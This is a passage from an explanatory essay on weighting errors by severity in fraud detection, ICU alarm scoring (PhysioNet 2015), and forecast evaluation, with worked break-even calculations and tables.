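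Multiplying the scores by the amounts after training caught twice as many fraudulent dollars as the plain model, and more than any weighting during training. But two thirds of the flagged dollars now belonged to honest customers, and average precision makes this look like the worst method. Multiplying by the square root of the amount was a compromise that caught 33.5% of fraudulent dollars with an average precision of 0.457. On a second, synthetic data set, nearly all the methods caught about 99% of the fraudulent dollars, so there was little left to improve.

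Training models to minimise financial losses can also work. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) fitted models to minimise the average cost per transfer, counting a fixed cost for every alert and the full transfer amount for every missed fraud. On 31,763 transfers from a large bank, one of these models saved the most money of the four tested but had the worst F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. On a public set of card payments, however, the cost-sensitive models did better on both savings and F1.

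Ranking by score times amount has a drawback, which Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe in their account of a system in use at Amazon. It sends almost every expensive order to an investigator and so delays honest customers' largest purchases. Their own threshold takes account of this. Rearranged, it is

threshold = (v×m + c + f) / (v×(m + d) + f)

where v is the value of the order, m the profit margin, c the cost of an investigation, f the cost of annoying an honest customer, and d the share of the value lost if a fraud goes through. Suppose m is 10%, d is 90%, c is $5 and f is $20. The threshold is then 29% for a $100 order and about 10% for a $10,000 one, and it never falls below 10%, because a false alarm also costs more when the order is large. The formula assumes that an honest order earns no profit once it is under investigation, which is too pessimistic if most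 customers are willing to wait.

### The 2015 competition on intensive-care alarms

A severity weight can have less effect than its size suggests, depending on the formula that contains it. In 2015 the medical data archive PhysioNet ran a competition for software that silences false heart alarms in intensive care. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, describe the data: 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms, which experts had labelled true or false. Teams trained their software on 750 of these alarms, and the organisers tested it on the other 500. The score was

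score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN false alarms silenced, FP false alarms kept, and FN true alarms silenced. The organisers added the factor of 5 to penalise silencing a true alarm especially harshly.

The factor of five was too small for ventricular fibrillation or flutter, one of the most dangerous rhythms, in which the heart quivers or beats too fast to pump blood properly. The training data contained 52 false alarms of this type and six true ones. Software that kept all 58 alarms would score 100 × 6/58, or 10, while software that silenced them all would score 100 × 52/(52 + 5×6), or 63.

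To find the weight at which keeping every alarm becomes the better choice, let T be the number of true alarms, F the number of false ones and w the weight on a miss. Keeping everything wins if

T / (T + F) > F / (F + wT)

which simplifies to

w > (F/T)²

For fibrillation, (52/6)² is about 75. If the organisers had just added up the penalties, keeping every alarm would have a penalty of F and silencing every alarm a penalty of wT, so the weight w would only have to exceed F/T, or about 8.7, for keeping them to be better. The competition's formula squares this ratio because it counts each false alarm as an error when the software keeps it and as a success when the software silences it.

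The next table repeats the calculation for every alarm type in the training data. Only the counts come from Clifford and colleagues. The other columns were calculated here from their formula.

| Alarm | False | True | Score if all kept | Score if all silenced | Break-even weight, competition score | Break-even weight, added costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heartbeat | 100 | 20 | 17 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
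| Extremely slow heartbeat | 45 | 45 | 50 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Extremely fast heartbeat | 8 | 131 | 94 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 253 | 90 | 26 | 36 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Fibrillation or flutter | 52 | 6 | 10 | 63 | 75 | 8.7 |
| All types together | 458 | 292 | 39 | 24 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A weight of five is enough for all the alarms together, so testing the formula on the pooled data would not have revealed the problem. The break-even weights also depend on the mix of alarms. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) warn in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* that the data do not necessarily reflect any particular hospital's false-alarm rate.

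The leading entrants did much better than either extreme. The best real-time entry, by Plešinger and colleagues, kept 92% of true alarms, silenced 88% of false ones and scored 81.39. The published scores imply that it silenced 12 of the 157 true alarms in the test and kept 42 false ones, while the runner-up silenced ten and kept 61. If the entries were ranked by a weighted sum of these errors, the runner-up would win once silencing a true alarm counted more than 9.5 times as much as keeping a false one. In a second event, where the software could use another 30 seconds of data, the best entry kept 99% of true alarms and silenced 80% of false ones.

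Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, later raised the real-time record to 83.08. They trained a separate model for each type of alarm and chose the penalty for a miss that gave the highest score. The best penalties were only 1 to 1.4 times the penalty for a false alarm, even though the competition's formula multiplies misses by 5. The team acknowledges that finding the true ratio would take a lengthy analysis of the risks to patients and the effect of false alarms on staff. Their software kept all the true fibrillation alarms in the test, but there were only six, so its actual sensitivity could be as low as 61%.

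Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, propose a weighted accuracy that avoids the squared ratio. Every case counts in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong. They prove that this ranks detectors exactly by total cost when each kind of error has a fixed cost. In their example, 20 of 100 cases are failures and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A detector that never fires has an ordinary accuracy of 80% but a weighted accuracy of about 31%. Another, which catches 15 failures and raises 30 false alarms, has an ordinary accuracy of 65% and a weighted accuracy of 71%. PhysioNet's 2022 competition on heart murmurs used a measure of this type, with weights of five for patients with a murmur, three for unclear cases and one for patients without a murmur, according to *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings*.

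### When severity is a guess

Most of these weights are guesses. *SecureBank* (2025) sets the cost of a missed fraud at 50 false alarms and says that this is an assumption. In its validation data, 13 missed frauds then account for 650 of the total cost of 684, so the result depends almost entirely on that assumption.

One response is to publish the break-even severity, the loss per failure at which a check pays for itself. For Rule B it is about $10,000 / 0.5, or $20,000 per attack. The firm's estimate of $8 million could be 400 times too high and B would still pay for itself, so the firm doesn't need a more precise estimate. Rule A breaks even at $150 per fraud, and the firm's estimate is $500. That leaves much less room for error, but small frauds are common enough for the firm to measure their cost.

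The break-even figure depends on other estimates, and for a rare failure the frequency may be the least reliable of them. If large attacks came once in 20 years instead of once in two, B would break even at $200,000. The figure can also shift as conditions change. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a detector that flags faulty reasoning by an AI model so that the system can try to repair it. In training, repairs fixed 16.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 76.5% of the right ones. Flagging therefore improved accuracy only if the detector's precision exceeded 76.5 / (16.1 + 76.5), or 82.6%. On new data, repairs worked less often and the break-even precision rose to 85.9%. A team that publishes a break-even figure should recalculate it whenever the system changes.

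It also helps to test a range of severity weights. *Strength Is Not Value* (2026) tests whether the statistically strongest rule for finding database errors also produces the lowest loss. The lowest-loss rule never ranked first on two measures of strength, and it ranked first on a third in about half of the runs. These results held whether a miss counted a tenth as much as a false alarm or ten times as much, so they did not depend on the ratio chosen within that range. To cover disasters, the range would have to extend much further.

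Lombardo and colleagues suggest averaging a detector's weighted accuracy over the plausible weights. Averaging the loss itself needs more care, because the largest losses dominate the result. Suppose an attack could cost anything from $80,000 to $800 million, and the loss is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range. The median loss is $8 million, but the mean is about $87 million. Raising the upper limit to $8 billion would raise the mean roughly eightfold, so the firm should report the results at both ends of the range as well as the mean.

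Money is a poor measure of some harms. With severity tiers like those for drug alerts, experts only have to rank harms, but they cannot use the tiers to work out how many false alarms are worth tolerating to prevent one death.

### When a large number can justify any alarm

Multiplying by severity creates the opposite danger to pruning by frequency, because a check can pass the test if someone imagines a bad enough disaster. Suppose an employee proposes Rule D to prevent an attack that has never happened. The employee thinks the attack would cost $10 billion and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. Rule D would raise 5,000 false alarms a year, at a cost of $250,000. Its expected benefit is $1 million a year, so it passes. If the chance were one in a million, the benefit would be $10,000 and the rule would fail. The firm could never collect records that would settle which probability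 is right. If the firm is worth less than $10 billion, it can reject that figure as an estimate of its own loss, but the firm's value doesn't limit the harm to other people.

A cap on the total number of alarms makes the proposed check compete with the existing ones. If the firm can review only the 6,200 or so alerts it gets now, D would displace about 5,000 of A's. B prevents about $20,000 of expected loss per alert, D $200 and A $167, so D still ranks slightly above A. But the manager can now see that adding D means giving up about $830,000 a year in measured savings for a guessed benefit. The cap limits the noise that an exaggerated estimate can create, though it doesn't correct the estimate.

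The cap has to apply to the whole system. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fraud by or against AI agents that spend money, gives an example with seven detectors. If each may flag 10% of harmless cases, together they send 47% of cases to review. The benchmark's guard therefore applies its limit to the combined score.

Someone also has to check that the cap is not too low. If reviewing the most valuable alert excluded by the cap would prevent more than $50 of harm, which is the cost of the review, the firm should hire more reviewers. U.S. Bank had this kind of evidence from its below-threshold tests, but it stopped the tests instead of hiring more reviewers.

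### Judging forecasts only by disasters

After a disaster, people ask which warnings would have predicted it, and a warning that is always on passes that test. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how this can make a bad forecaster look better than a good one. The paper simulates 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster always gives the predictable part as the forecast, which is the best anyone can do. The other, the "extremist", adds 2.5 to it every time.

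| | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

A forecaster who makes extreme predictions does best on the highest outcomes because those outcomes are high partly through luck, which an honest forecast cannot include. If the noise is small enough, the best forecaster does best there too, so the problem is worst for events that are hard to predict. This problem can have serious consequences for forecasters. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

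Counting every case but giving extra weight to disasters does not fully solve the problem if the forecast is a probability. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a disaster is p, and errors count w times as much when a disaster happens. According to the formula that Lerch and colleagues give, applied to a yes/no event, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

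With p = 1% and w = 50, the reported figure is 34%. This inflation is not a problem for a yes/no alarm, because the reported figure passes 50% exactly when the calibrated probability passes 1/51, which is the right threshold if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Weighting misses by severity therefore encourages the right number of alarms, provided that false alarms still count against the detector. Probabilities should stay calibrated, with the severity weights applied afterwards, as Elkan recommends for training.

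Some scores can emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. One of them sets a danger level in advance and, in every case, scores the probabilities the forecaster gave for exceeding that level and any higher one. A forecaster who exaggerates the danger is then penalised on every quiet day. In the simulation, this score ranked the best forecaster first again, with a penalty of 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. But a third forecaster, who gave the same general forecast every time, had a penalty of 0.019, so the score hardly distinguished skill from a lack of information. Weighting cannot make up for a shortage of extreme cases, and in further simulations Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasts.

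Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. About one in ten days with a predicted 10% chance of disaster should end in disaster. The equivalent for a safety check is to count what followed each alarm and each time it raised no alarm, including cases where nothing happened.

Teams should also fix the weights before anyone sees the results, or they can choose the ones that favour their own check. The same applies to AI benchmarks. Suppose each of the ten questions about serious crime in the earlier 10,000-question example counted 100 times. A model that failed all ten would then lose about nine percentage points instead of 0.1. A developer who chose that factor after seeing which models failed could move almost any model up or down the ranking.
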